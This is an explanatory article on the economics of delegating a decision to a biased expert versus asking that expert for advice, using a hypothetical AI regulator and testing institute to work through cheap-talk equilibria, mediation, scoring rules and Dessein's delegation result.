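# Delegating decisions to biased experts versus asking them for advice

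## What is the choice between asking an expert and letting the expert decide?

People with the right to make a decision often know less about it than someone else does. A finance minister knows less about inflation than the central bank's staff, and a legislature knows less about chemicals than the agency that tests them. Those with the right to decide can ask the expert for advice and then decide themselves, or they can let the expert decide. The choice matters mainly because the two sides often want different things, and since the late 1970s economists have studied which option does less damage when they do.

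In a simple example, a regulator must set the level of precaution for a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (no safeguards) to 1 (the most the regulator could ever want). An institute has tested the model and knows the right level, but the regulator does not. Whatever the tests show, the institute would want somewhat more precaution than the regulator would. No real regulator uses such a scale, but institutes of roughly this kind exist. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test advanced AI models.

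The regulator is the decision-maker, which holds the right to decide and may keep it or hand it over. The institute is the expert, the better-informed party, which advises or decides. Economists usually call them "principal" and "agent", or "receiver" and "sender" when the subject is advice. The state, written θ, is the fact that determines the best decision and that only the expert knows. Here it is the right level, meaning the level the regulator would choose if it knew everything the institute knows. The bias, written b, is the distance between the decision the expert wants and the one the decision-maker would want if equally informed. If b is 0.1, the institute wants 0.6 when θ is 0.5, and 0.3 when θ is 0.2.

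Calling the institute "biased" means only that it prefers a different decision from the regulator. The institute may well be the wiser of the two, and a citizen might prefer its 0.6 to the regulator's 0.5. Decisions are judged by the regulator's preferences only because the regulator chooses between advice and delegation. Its loss is the expected squared distance between the decision taken and the one it would want if informed. If θ is 0.5, a decision of 0.6 misses by 0.1 and gives a loss of 0.01, while a miss of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.09. The regulator must choose an arrangement before the test results come in, so the expected loss averages over all the possible values of θ.

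### What advice costs and what delegation costs

If the regulator asks, the institute's answer is cheap talk, meaning advice that nobody can check, that binds nobody and that does not directly change anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that such advice still has consequences because the listener acts on it. Their simplest case is a firm that must put a new employee into a demanding job or an easy one. She knows her own ability, and both sides do better when the job suits it, so she tells the truth and the firm believes her. In practice, the firm has let her choose the job. If b were zero, the regulator and the institute would be in the same position, and asking would lead to the same decision as delegating.

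When b is 0.1, the institute has a reason to exaggerate. If θ is 0.5, it wants the regulator to choose 0.6, so it has a reason to report 0.6. A regulator that knows b can subtract 0.1 from the report, but the institute can foresee this and report 0.7, and if the regulator subtracts 0.2, the institute can report 0.8. Farrell and Rabin describe the same escalation with a worker who wants her employer to think she is slightly more able than she is. No discount solves this, so the regulator can't infer θ exactly from the report. At best it can learn something rougher, such as that the right level is high rather than low. The regulator still decides in its own interest, but it may set the same level for a model that needs 0.5 and one that needs 0.8.

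Under full delegation, the expert decides without limits. The institute has nobody to mislead, so it uses everything it knows. Its decisions follow the tests closely, but each is 0.1 higher than the regulator would like, which economists call a loss of control. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, describe the same trade-off inside firms, where employees know local conditions better than their managers do, citing Jensen and Meckling (1992). A regulator that relies on advice gets the level right on average but sometimes sets it too high or too low in particular cases, while one that delegates always errs in the same direction, by an amount it could have predicted.

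The decision-maker can also use limited delegation, where the expert chooses from a set of options that the decision-maker has fixed beforehand, such as a range with a ceiling. Suppose the institute may choose any level up to 0.9. For a model with θ at 0.85, it would prefer 0.95 but has to settle for 0.9, which cuts the gap from θ from 0.1 to 0.05. A ceiling of 0.6 would restrain the institute more often, but a model with θ at 0.9 would then get 0.6.

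Either kind of delegation depends on commitment, which is the decision-maker's ability to keep to the arrangement after seeing what the expert does. Once the institute has chosen 0.6, a regulator that knows b can work out that θ is 0.5, and it would rather have 0.5. If it steps in, the institute will expect the same next time and choose 0.7, and the arrangement will have become advice again. A regulator that promises to adopt any recommendation up to 0.9, and to set 0.9 if the institute asks for more, has delegated with a ceiling of 0.9, provided it keeps the promise. Without any promise, the regulator is only asking for advice, though the procedure may look exactly the same.

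The party with the legal right to decide may not be the one that controls the decision. Economists call the legal right formal authority and the actual control real authority. A regulator that signs whatever the institute sends it keeps formal authority, but the institute has real authority.

### Why the institute may want a different decision

Part of an institute's knowledge is a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim, such as the claim that a model will cause a catastrophe. To turn a credence into a level of precaution, somebody must also judge how much a catastrophe matters compared with the cost of the safeguards. In a simple example, the regulator multiplies the credence by this weight, so a credence of 10 per cent and a weight of 5 give a precaution level of 0.5.

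The institute may share the 10 per cent probability estimate but put a weight of 6 on catastrophe, and multiplying the two gives 0.6. The two bodies then differ in values, and further tests will not resolve their disagreement because they already agree about what the tests show.

The institute may also share the regulator's weight of 5 but put the probability at 12 per cent, which again gives 0.6. Often this is because the institute has seen more evidence. The regulator would also move to 12 per cent if it saw the same results, so 0.6 is the right level by its own standards and there is no bias. But two people can look at identical evidence and reach different probabilities because they started from different ones. Economists call the probability someone holds before seeing the evidence a prior, and say that such people have differing priors. Van den Steen, of Harvard Business School, studies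 a principal and an agent who openly disagree about which decision is likelier to succeed even though neither has private information. With differing priors, it is unclear what the regulator's loss is. The regulator will count the institute's extra 0.1 as an error, but if the institute started from the sounder probability, 0.6 would have been better by the regulator's own values.

The institute's staff may agree with the regulator on both numbers and still press for 0.6 to protect their careers. They would be publicly blamed for clearing a model that did harm, but not for delaying a harmless one by three months. A body whose funding grows with the danger it reports has a similar motive. Such interests can also distort advice in ways unrelated to how much precaution the adviser wants. An adviser who wants a reputation for being right is tempted to report whatever the listener already thinks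 likely, even when the test results suggest otherwise.

These cases can look the same to the regulator, because the institute recommends 0.6 in each. The basic theory models only a difference in values, where both parties would agree on θ if both could see it but would still want decisions b apart. The model also applies to a budget motive that always raises the institute's preferred decision by the same 0.1, because the algebra is identical. It does not cover an expert who cares how the advice makes him look, because giving him the decision may change what he wants. It also does not cover differing priors, where the parties disagree about θ itself.

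### What the basic model assumes

Economists writing about advice and those writing about delegation use the same simple worked example, and the regulator and the institute fit it under a few assumptions.

The state θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so before any tests the regulator considers every level equally likely. If it had to decide then, without an expert, its best choice would be 0.5. Its expected loss would be the average squared distance between 0.5 and θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Real regulators rarely start out this uninformed, because they can learn something about this year's models from last year's. The decision, unlike θ, can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so an institute free to decide would choose 1.05 if it found that θ was 0.95.

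Squared loss in the example means that doubling a miss quadruples the loss, and that too much precaution is as bad for the regulator as too little. The symmetry is harder to accept for AI, because anyone who takes catastrophe seriously will think a level 0.3 too low far worse than a level 0.3 too high. The set-up also assumes that precaution can be set anywhere on a continuous scale, so it has to change when a regulator can only approve or refuse an AI model. *Accept or Reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) analyses a choice of that kind.

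The regulator knows that the institute's bias, b, is 0.1 whatever the tests show, and the institute knows that the regulator knows this. The regulator therefore never has to wonder whether their interests align in a particular case. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's laboratory game, by contrast, a worker and a manager want the same project in three situations and opposite projects in a fourth, and only the worker can see which situation has come up. An institute that agrees with its regulator about chatbots but disagrees sharply about models that can help with weapons would resemble that worker more than the expert with a fixed b.

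There are no payments, so the regulator cannot reward the institute for accurate reports or fine it for exaggeration. This assumption is fairly realistic for two public bodies, but much less so for, say, the sale of financial products. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000), a study with funding from Britain's Financial Services Authority, includes monetary transfers in its analysis.

Finally, the institute can prove only some of what it knows. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) separates the work on cheap talk from a rival approach in which experts hold information that others can verify, so an expert can keep quiet but cannot lie. An AI institute can hand over the log of a test in which a model wrote working malware, but the regulator has to trust the institute staff's judgement of what the same model would do outside the test.

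Two further conditions usually go unstated, though Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof count them among the key ones: the expert knows the state fully, and the decision-maker has no private information. In the example, the institute's tests never leave it unsure, and the regulator has no confidential file that the institute hasn't read. For AI, the first condition is a major simplification, because real institutes are estimating too.

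### Where the theory comes from

Research on delegation and research on advice developed in parallel. Bengt Holmström studied delegation in his doctoral research at Stanford in the late 1970s, when he also wrote the working paper *On Decentralization, Incentives and Control* (1977). He asked which decisions a principal should let a better-informed agent choose from. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied advice in *Strategic Information Transmission*, where a better-informed sender gives the receiver a signal that may be noisy, and the receiver then takes an action that determines how both of them fare. Their article and Holmström's discussion paper *On the Theory of Delegation* cite each other. Around 2000, Ottaviani and Wouter Dessein each compared delegation with advice in Crawford and Sobel's framework. Later writers mostly start from Dessein (2002), who concluded in *Authority and Communication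 in Organizations* that the principal should prefer to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

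## How much can be learned from an expert who wants a different decision?

Dessein's comparison of delegation with advice depends on how much a decision-maker loses by relying on advice, which Crawford and Sobel's model lets us calculate. The regulator can't trust an exact report from the institute, which wants slightly more precaution than the regulator does, but it can trust a vaguer one. If the institute can say only "low" or "high", exaggerating would mean asking for much more precaution, which may be more than the institute itself wants.

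### Which reports the regulator can believe

Suppose the institute says "low" when θ is below some cut-off t and "high" when θ is above it. A regulator that hears "low" knows only that θ is between 0 and t, so its best choice is the midpoint, t/2. If it hears "high", its best choice is (1 + t)/2.

The regulator can rely on these words only if the institute never gains by using the wrong one. An institute that finds θ exactly at t must therefore be indifferent between the two words. It wants a decision of t + 0.1, so t + 0.1 must be halfway between the regulator's two decisions. The halfway point is t/2 + 0.25, so the cut-off is t = 0.3.

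The institute says "low" for any θ below 0.3, and the regulator sets 0.15. For any higher θ it says "high", and the regulator sets 0.65. When θ is 0.2, the institute wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. A cut-off of 0.5 would not work. The regulator would set 0.25 or 0.75, and if θ were 0.45, the institute would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say "high".

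The "low" interval has length 0.3 and the "high" interval has length 0.7, so the regulator learns more from "low". An institute that always wants extra precaution gives up something when it says little is needed, which makes that statement more informative.

The same reasoning covers finer reports. Take two neighbouring intervals, one running from t₀ to t₁ and the next from t₁ to t₂. An institute at the boundary wants t₁ + b, which must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

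t₁ + b = (t₀ + 2t₁ + t₂)/4

Rearranging gives t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. With j intervals, the later ones exceed the first by 4b, 8b and so on, which adds up to 2bj(j − 1). The whole scale has length 1, so j intervals fit only if b is below 1/(2j(j − 1)). Two intervals need b below 1/4, three need b below 1/12, and four need b below 1/24. When b is 0.1, three intervals would need extra lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2, more than the whole scale.

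The step of 4b is specific to the uniform state and squared loss. Crawford and Sobel showed that under much more general assumptions the expert still, in effect, reports only which interval the state lies in. Their proof that such equilibria exist contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* without changing the theorem.

When θ is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length ℓ, its average squared distance from the midpoint is ℓ²/12. θ falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the interval adds ℓ³/12 to the regulator's loss. For lengths of 0.3 and 0.7, the total loss is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. Without advice the loss was 0.083, so even this crude report removes more than 60 per cent of it. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the general formula, which amounts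 to a loss of 1/(12j²) + b²(j² − 1)/3. The first term is the loss from j equal intervals, and the second is the loss added by making them unequal enough to keep the expert honest.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Their lengths | Loss with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.061 |
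| 0.25 or more | 1 | the whole scale | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, the institute would say "high" whatever it found, so the regulator learns nothing and sets 0.5.

An expert's bias may change with circumstances, and the quality of advice changes with it. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. In their main example, she can make five distinctions about local conditions after news of weak demand and none after news of strong demand. Headquarters does best by publishing a deliberately vague demand forecast, after which she can make either four distinctions or two.

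### Why advice may convey nothing at all

The table shows the most that advice can convey at each level of bias. Advice can also convey nothing at any level of bias, even when b is zero and the two sides want the same thing. If the regulator ignores the institute's reports, the institute loses nothing by sending the same report whatever the tests show. If the reports don't depend on the tests, the regulator is right to ignore them. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so this situation, which economists call babbling, can persist.

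Most economists nevertheless expect the finest set of intervals that the bias allows. Both sides prefer it before the test results come in, because the institute's expected loss is always the regulator's loss plus b², so anything that lowers one lowers the other. Jain and Roy also use a criterion that rules out an equilibrium if an expert who found the lowest possible state would want to reveal it. Suppose the two sides are babbling, b is 0.1 and θ turns out to be 0. The institute wants 0.1 and gets 0.5. If it could convince the regulator that θ was 0, it would get 0 and miss by only 0.1, so babbling fails the criterion. With two intervals it gets 0.15, which is closer to what it wants than 0 is, so it has no reason to reveal more.

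These arguments explain why the two sides would like to reach the finest equilibrium, but don't show that they will. Jain and Roy concede that they can't rule out babbling and that their results fail if it occurs. However, people in laboratory experiments often report more honestly than even the finest equilibrium predicts.

### What a neutral mediator adds

The regulator might learn more if the institute reported to a neutral third party instead. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009), Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues studied a mediator who hears the expert in private and then recommends a decision that the decision-maker can reject. They proved that the loss can't fall below b(1 − b)/3, and that a well-designed mediator achieves this minimum for any b up to 1/2.

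A mediator helps by adding noise to the institute's reports. Only passing them on, or making them vaguer, would add nothing, because the institute could do that itself. Under one of the best rules that Goltsman and colleagues describe for b = 0.1, the mediator recommends 0.1 if the institute reports a θ below 0.04, 0.18 if the reported θ is between 0.04 and 0.32, and 0.66 if it is higher. But in one case out of 126, chosen at random, the mediator recommends 0.1 whatever the institute has reported.

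Without the random cases, a regulator that received the lowest recommendation would know that θ was below 0.04 and would set 0.02. An institute with θ at 0.03 wants 0.13, so it would claim a higher θ and get 0.18. With the random cases, about one in six of the lowest recommendations is noise, so the regulator's best guess on receiving one is exactly 0.1. The institute is therefore willing to report a very low θ truthfully, and the regulator gets three categories instead of two.

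At this bias, a mediator can reduce the loss only slightly, from 0.031 to 0.030. The improvement is larger at a bias of 0.25, where direct advice conveys nothing and leaves a loss of 0.083, while a mediator can bring it down to 0.0625. Above a bias of 1/2, a mediator can't help either.

The two sides can sometimes do as well without a mediator by talking more than once. Goltsman and colleagues rely on a two-round conversation devised by Krishna and Morgan. When b is 0.1, the institute first says whether θ is below 0.2, and if it is, the regulator sets 0.1. If it isn't, the two sides run a lottery by sending messages simultaneously, so that neither controls the result. With probability 4/9 the conversation stops and the regulator sets 0.6. Otherwise the institute says whether θ is above 0.4, and the regulator sets 0.3 or 0.7. The risk of ending up with 0.6 deters an institute with θ just under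 0.2 from claiming that it is higher, and the loss is again 0.030. Goltsman and colleagues proved that a conversation of finitely many rounds can match the best mediator when b is at most 1/8, but not when b is between 1/8 and 1/2. In longer conversations the institute can still convey some information at biases up to about 0.35, so the limit of 1/4 applies only to a single report.

A public body would find the noisy mediator hard to defend. One time in 126, the regulator would receive advice to set almost no safeguards for a model that might be the most dangerous of the year. That risk is worth taking under the theory's assumption that too much precaution is as bad as too little.

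### Asking for a probability instead of a decision

Even if the regulator asks the institute only for its credence and applies its own weight to it, the institute has the same reason to misreport the number if it cares what the regulator does with it. If both bodies put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, but the institute gives catastrophe a weight of 6 and the regulator gives it 5, the institute can get the 0.6 it wants by reporting 12 per cent. The gap between what the two bodies want now grows with the credence, so the interval lengths above don't carry over, but the regulator has no more reason to believe an exact number than before.

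In statistics, a standard way to get honest probabilities from an expert is to pay her by a scoring rule, which sets her payment based on her forecast and what then happens. A scoring rule is proper if the expert expects to earn the most by reporting her true belief. Some rules that look sensible are not proper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) discusses one that pays a weather forecaster the probability she gave to whatever weather occurred. A forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70 per cent would expect to earn 0.58 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of rain.

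The quadratic scoring rule solves this by charging the expert a squared penalty. If she reports a probability r, she pays (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. When her true belief is p, her expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Her report affects only the second term, which is zero only if she reports p. This assumes that she cares only about her average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a proper rule may stop being proper for an expert who dislikes risk, though a principal who knows her attitude to risk can adjust the payments to make it proper again.

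The rule also assumes that the expert has no stake in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who plans a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. Suppose the mayor moves indoors at 40 per cent, the kickback is £100, and the penalties are scaled so that a completely wrong forecast costs the forecaster £1,000. If she believes the chance is 35 per cent, reporting 40 raises her expected penalty by £2.50 and earns her £100. She would do the same for any belief between about 8 and 40 per cent. The mayor would have to raise the maximum penalty to £1 million to ensure that the forecaster lies only when her true estimate is within one percentage point of the threshold.

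Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the expert's stake from her pay, so the mayor would deduct £100 whenever the ceremony moved indoors. He proved that payments make honesty the best policy for an expert with such a stake only if they equal a proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision. The mayor therefore has to know the stake. If the mayor knows it only to within £10, the forecaster can gain up to £20 by lying, although she will mostly lie near the threshold, where the choice of venue matters little to the mayor. Keeping the threshold secret reduces the temptation to lie but doesn't remove it. The forecaster may also refuse to take part, and the mayor may have to offer her as much as the whole stake to be sure of her cooperation. Boutilier concludes that a decision-maker should look for experts whose interests are close to her own or small in comparison. The scheme works better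 when the expert's bias comes from kickbacks than when it comes from convictions, since a regulator can't easily put a price on how much an institute's staff want to avoid a catastrophe.

### When the decision changes what happens

An AI regulator's choice affects the chance of harm, whereas a mayor's choice of venue doesn't affect the weather. The regulator's choice also determines which forecasts anyone can check, because nobody learns what a refused model would have done. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for choices like this. Traders bet on the result of each option, the decision-maker picks one, and the organisers cancel the bets on the others.

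*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that paying for accurate forecasts can lead to a worse decision even when the expert doesn't care which option is chosen. In its example, a company will invest in solar or wind, whichever looks likelier to make a profit, and pays traders for improving the forecast for the option it chooses. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If he reports both beliefs truthfully, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he hasn't changed the wind forecast. If he reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which he believes is the worse investment, and he expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

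Othman and Sandholm, who first noticed the problem, proved that when the decision-maker takes the option with the highest reported chance of success, no symmetric scoring rule gives a single expert the right incentives. They constructed an asymmetric rule that does, but found that traders in a decision market can always gain by exaggerating. Chen and colleagues showed that to get honest forecasts for every option, the decision-maker must give each option some chance of being chosen. A regulator using such a scheme would occasionally have to approve a model it believed it should refuse.

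Some forecasters can also change the outcome themselves. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give two examples: a market on terrorist attacks might reward terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product launch might reward sabotage. They identified all the proper scoring rules that avoid such rewards and found that, with n forecasters, these rules may in the worst case cost the organiser roughly n times as much as an ordinary rule.

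*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that a principal who always follows the expert's recommendation can in general reward honesty only about which option is best and how much it is worth on average. The way to do this is to give or sell the expert shares in the result. If she also pays for accurate forecasts of the details, she gives him a reason to favour predictable options. Under the quadratic rule, for example, an expert can score 1 by recommending an option that is certain to fail, but can expect only 0.1 from recommending the best option if it has ten equally likely outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) offers a partial solution. If the principal knows that the options differ in value by at least some minimum, she can add an accuracy bonus too small to outweigh that difference.

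Giving an expert a share in the result fully aligns him with the decision-maker only if he has no preferences of his own. An institute that wants 0.1 more precaution than the regulator would still want some of it after receiving a share in the regulator's result. If the share mattered to the institute as much as its own preference, its bias would halve to 0.05, and the regulator's loss from relying on its advice would fall from 0.031 to 0.016.

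## Why can letting a biased expert decide beat asking for advice?

An institute with full delegation sets the level it wants, θ + b, whatever the tests show. The regulator wants θ, so every decision is off by b and the regulator's loss is b². When b is 0.1, the regulator loses 0.01, about a third of the 0.031 it loses with the best advice the institute can credibly give. Dessein's case for delegation rests on this comparison. As the bias shrinks, the loss from delegation becomes an even smaller fraction of the loss from advice.

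| Bias b | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation | Regulator's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | Full delegation |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | Full delegation |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.01 | Full delegation |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.0625 | Full delegation |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.09 | Deciding alone |

In the last two rows advice conveys nothing, so the figure for advice is simply the loss from deciding alone.

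*The Economics of Advice* proves that in this example full delegation beats advice whenever advice conveys anything. With j intervals, the regulator's loss from advice is 1/(12j²) + b²(j² − 1)/3. The first term is the loss from hearing only a category, and the second is the loss from keeping the institute honest. The second term is exactly b² with two intervals and larger with more, so it is at least as large as the whole loss under full delegation, which is b². The first term makes the total loss from advice larger still.

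At a bias of 0.25 the institute's advice becomes worthless, but delegating is still better than deciding alone until the bias reaches about 0.289. At that point the loss from delegating, b², equals the 1/12 lost by always setting 0.5. Suppose b is 0.27. With advice, the regulator would set 0.5 every time and lose 0.083 on average. If the institute decided, it would set 0.37 when θ is 0.1 and 1.17 when θ is 0.9. Both levels are much too high for the regulator, but because they rise with θ, the average loss is only 0.073. Above 0.289 the regulator does better by ignoring the institute and setting 0.5 itself. In this example the regulator should either delegate or decide alone, because informative advice is never its best option.

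### Why advice improves so slowly

Even an institute with a tiny bias can't give nearly exact advice. When b is 0.01, the regulator can believe reports that sort the test results into at most seven categories, and the highest category runs from about 0.74 to 1. The regulator's decision can therefore be about 0.13 away from the one it would make if it saw the results itself, even though the two sides' preferred decisions differ by only 0.01.

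This happens because each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it. That is only 0.04 here, but it adds up over six steps, so the seventh interval is 0.24 longer than the first.

The number of categories also grows slowly as the bias falls. Since j intervals fit only if 2bj(j − 1) is below 1, the largest possible j is roughly 1/√(2b), and the bias has to fall to a quarter before the regulator gets twice as many categories. Putting j² = 1/(2b) into the formula makes each of its two terms about b/6, so the loss from advice is about b/3. (*The Economics of Advice*, a preliminary draft, has this loss shrinking with the square root of b, but only because it prints j in the first term where Jain and Roy have j².)

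Halving a small bias halves the loss from advice but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter. In the example, the loss from advice is about 3 times the loss from delegation when the bias b is 0.1, and 33 times when b is 0.01. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof sum up Dessein's intuition by calling the bias in advice an order of magnitude larger than the bias in delegated decisions.

### A constant error against a scattered one

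Advice sometimes does better than delegation. When b is 0.1, the regulator sets 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". If θ is within 0.1 of either figure, the regulator's choice is closer to θ than the institute's would have been. This happens 40 per cent of the time. In the other 60 per cent, the institute would have done better, sometimes by a lot. If θ is 1, the regulator sets 0.65 and misses by 0.35, for a loss of 0.12, twelve times the loss from delegation.

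When the regulator relies on advice, it makes errors because the institute can't credibly tell it everything it knows. These errors average out to zero, but squared loss penalizes each one. Under delegation, the institute's error is always 0.1.

The regulator puts up with an error it could easily correct because, if it did correct it, the institute would go back to exaggerating. *The Economics of Advice* describes delegation as a credible way to commit to decisions that the decision-maker would rather change afterwards, and uses financial advisers to show the value of that commitment. Some customers follow a recommendation to the letter, while others know the adviser's bias and discount for it, and the adviser can't tell which kind a customer is. If half the customers are of each kind and the bias b is 0.1, the adviser recommends θ + 0.2. The sceptics subtract 0.2 and get exactly what they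 want. The trusting customers end up 0.2 too high and lose 0.04, so the average loss is 0.02.

If every customer trusted the adviser, he would recommend θ + 0.1 and each customer would lose 0.01. If every customer were sceptical, each would lose 0.031. Any one customer gains by being sceptical, but a sceptical population loses about three times as much as a trusting one. A single regulator can't gain this way, because the institute advising it knows whether the regulator is sceptical. The best the regulator can do is commit to following the recommendation, which is delegation.

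A regulator could also reproduce the result of advice by delegating the decision and letting the institute choose only 0.15 or 0.65. The institute would pick 0.15 when θ is below 0.3 and 0.65 otherwise, so the decisions would be the same as with advice and the loss would again be 0.031. *The Economics of Advice* makes the general point that a decision-maker who can commit can copy any outcome that advice produces, so the best form of delegation is never worse than advice.

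Committing lets the regulator lengthen the list. If it adds a third permitted level of 1.0, the institute will choose it whenever θ is above 0.725, and the regulator's loss falls from 0.031 to 0.024. This wouldn't work without a promise, because the regulator would infer from a choice of 1.0 that θ was between 0.725 and 1 and would set about 0.86 instead. The institute would then adjust its choices to that. Full delegation puts every level on the list, and a ceiling improves on it slightly by removing the highest ones.

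Before the test results come in, the institute also prefers delegation, because its expected loss is zero when it decides and 0.041 when it advises.

### Bias relative to uncertainty

A bias of 0.1 is small if the regulator thinks θ could be anything from 0 to 1, but it matters more when the regulator already knows roughly what θ is. Suppose that experience with last year's models tells the regulator that θ lies between 0.4 and 0.7, with every value equally likely. Deciding alone, it would set 0.55, never miss by more than 0.15, and lose 0.0075 on average. If it delegated, it would still lose 0.01, because the institute would still add its 0.1. The regulator should therefore keep the decision.

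The next table keeps b at 0.1 and narrows the range in which the regulator knows θ to lie.

| Width of the range | Deciding alone | Advice | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.010 |

If the range has width w, only the ratio b/w matters. Advice conveys some information if b is below w/4, and full delegation beats deciding alone if b is below 0.289w, which for this b means a range wider than about 0.35. Here 0.289w is the standard deviation of θ, the usual measure of its spread. With squared loss, the expected loss is always the square of the standard deviation when the regulator decides alone and b² under full delegation. The regulator therefore prefers delegating to deciding alone whenever the bias is smaller than the standard deviation, however θ is distributed. In the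 uniform example, this is the exact form of Dessein's condition that the conflict must not be too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

So the case for delegating to an institute with a given bias is strongest for a new kind of model and weakens as the regulator gains experience.

For delegation to be better, the institute must also be able to remove enough of the uncertainty. Suppose θ could be anything from 0 to 1, but the tests are so crude that the institute's best estimate is always between 0.35 and 0.65, with every value in that range equally likely. The institute would set its estimate plus 0.1. The uncertainty that the tests can't resolve adds the same loss whoever decides, so it can be left out of the comparison. The remaining loss is 0.01 from delegating and 0.0075 from deciding alone, so the regulator should decide alone, even though it knows very little and the institute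 is better informed.

### When θ is not evenly spread

In real decisions, θ is rarely spread evenly over a scale. *The Economics of Advice* reports that an earlier version of Dessein's paper extends the result to more general distributions of θ, and to other preferences that are symmetric and convex. Symmetric means that a miss upwards hurts as much as an equal miss downwards, and convex means, roughly, that each further step away from the ideal hurts at least as much as the one before. In all these cases the bias must add a constant amount, as it does here, and be small enough.

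How small the bias must be for delegation to beat advice depends heavily on the distribution of θ, the level a model needs. Suppose that nine models in ten are ordinary and need a level between 0.45 and 0.55, while the tenth is dangerous and needs a level between 0.9 and 1. With a bias of 0.1, the institute can credibly say "ordinary" or "dangerous", and the regulator then sets 0.5 or 0.95. Even an institute that finds θ at 0.55 has no reason to lie, because it wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.95. The regulator never misses by more than 0.05, and its average loss is about 0.0008. Full delegation would give a loss of 0.01, twelve times as much.

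If the bias falls to 0.01, delegation beats advice. Advice can now split each group in two, which gives a loss of 0.0003, but delegation gives a loss of only 0.0001. Dessein's result holds, but the bias has to be small relative to the uncertainty that remains after the institute has said everything it can credibly say. Here θ still has a range of 0.1 within each group, so delegation is better only if b is below about 0.029. A regulator that looked only at the overall spread of θ would wrongly delegate at a bias of 0.1.

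Foerster and Habermacher similarly summarise Dessein as finding that decision-makers often delegate to avoid losing information, but may keep authority and accept vague advice when objectives differ considerably. The second case cannot arise in the uniform example, because as objectives diverge, advice there becomes uninformative before delegation stops being worthwhile. Anyone who uses the example's figures as a general guide will therefore underrate advice, particularly when the important facts fall into a few well-separated categories.

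### Which assumptions the argument needs

The loss from delegation is b² only if the gap between the two sides is the same in every case. If the gap varies, the loss is the average of the squared gaps, and rare large disagreements dominate it. An institute that agrees with the regulator about nine models in ten and wants 0.5 more precaution for the tenth has an average bias of 0.05. Delegating to it gives the regulator an expected loss of 0.025, ten times the loss from a constant bias of 0.05. Advice changes as well, because the regulator no longer knows in which cases to distrust the institute. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that with this kind of conflict, either delegating or asking for advice can be better.

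The figure of b/3 for advice assumes that lying doesn't hurt the expert. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* drops this assumption and subtracts from his payoff k times the squared distance between the truth and his claim. It proves that if k is at least 1/4, advice beats delegation for any bias up to 3/16, and its numerical results extend this to every bias. At k = 1/4, a lie of 0.2 hurts the expert as much as a decision 0.1 away from the one he wants. If he can't misrepresent the facts at all, advice reveals everything and always wins, as Dessein pointed out. Institute staff who would be ashamed to falsify a probability, or who fear that a later test will expose them, are in this position to some degree. I think the assumption about lying is the most fragile step in the argument, because a fairly modest dislike of lying is enough to reverse the conclusion.

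The argument assumes that the two sides reach the finest set of categories the bias allows, which favors advice. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that they may instead get stuck with uninformative advice, whereas delegation has only one equilibrium. The danger is greater if the expert has to work to become informed, because an expert who is ignored has no reason to find anything out.

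The comparison so far allows the institute only a single direct report, and a neutral mediator can often get more information out of it. But Goltsman and colleagues proved that a mediator can reduce the loss to b(1 − b)/3 at best. This is above b² for every bias below 1/4 and equal to it at 1/4, so full delegation does better than any mediator whenever direct advice can convey any information. When the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, mediation does better. At a bias of 0.3, for example, the regulator's loss with the best mediator is 0.07, lower than if it delegated or decided alone. Dessein also found cases in which the decision-maker should hand control to an intermediary instead of the expert.

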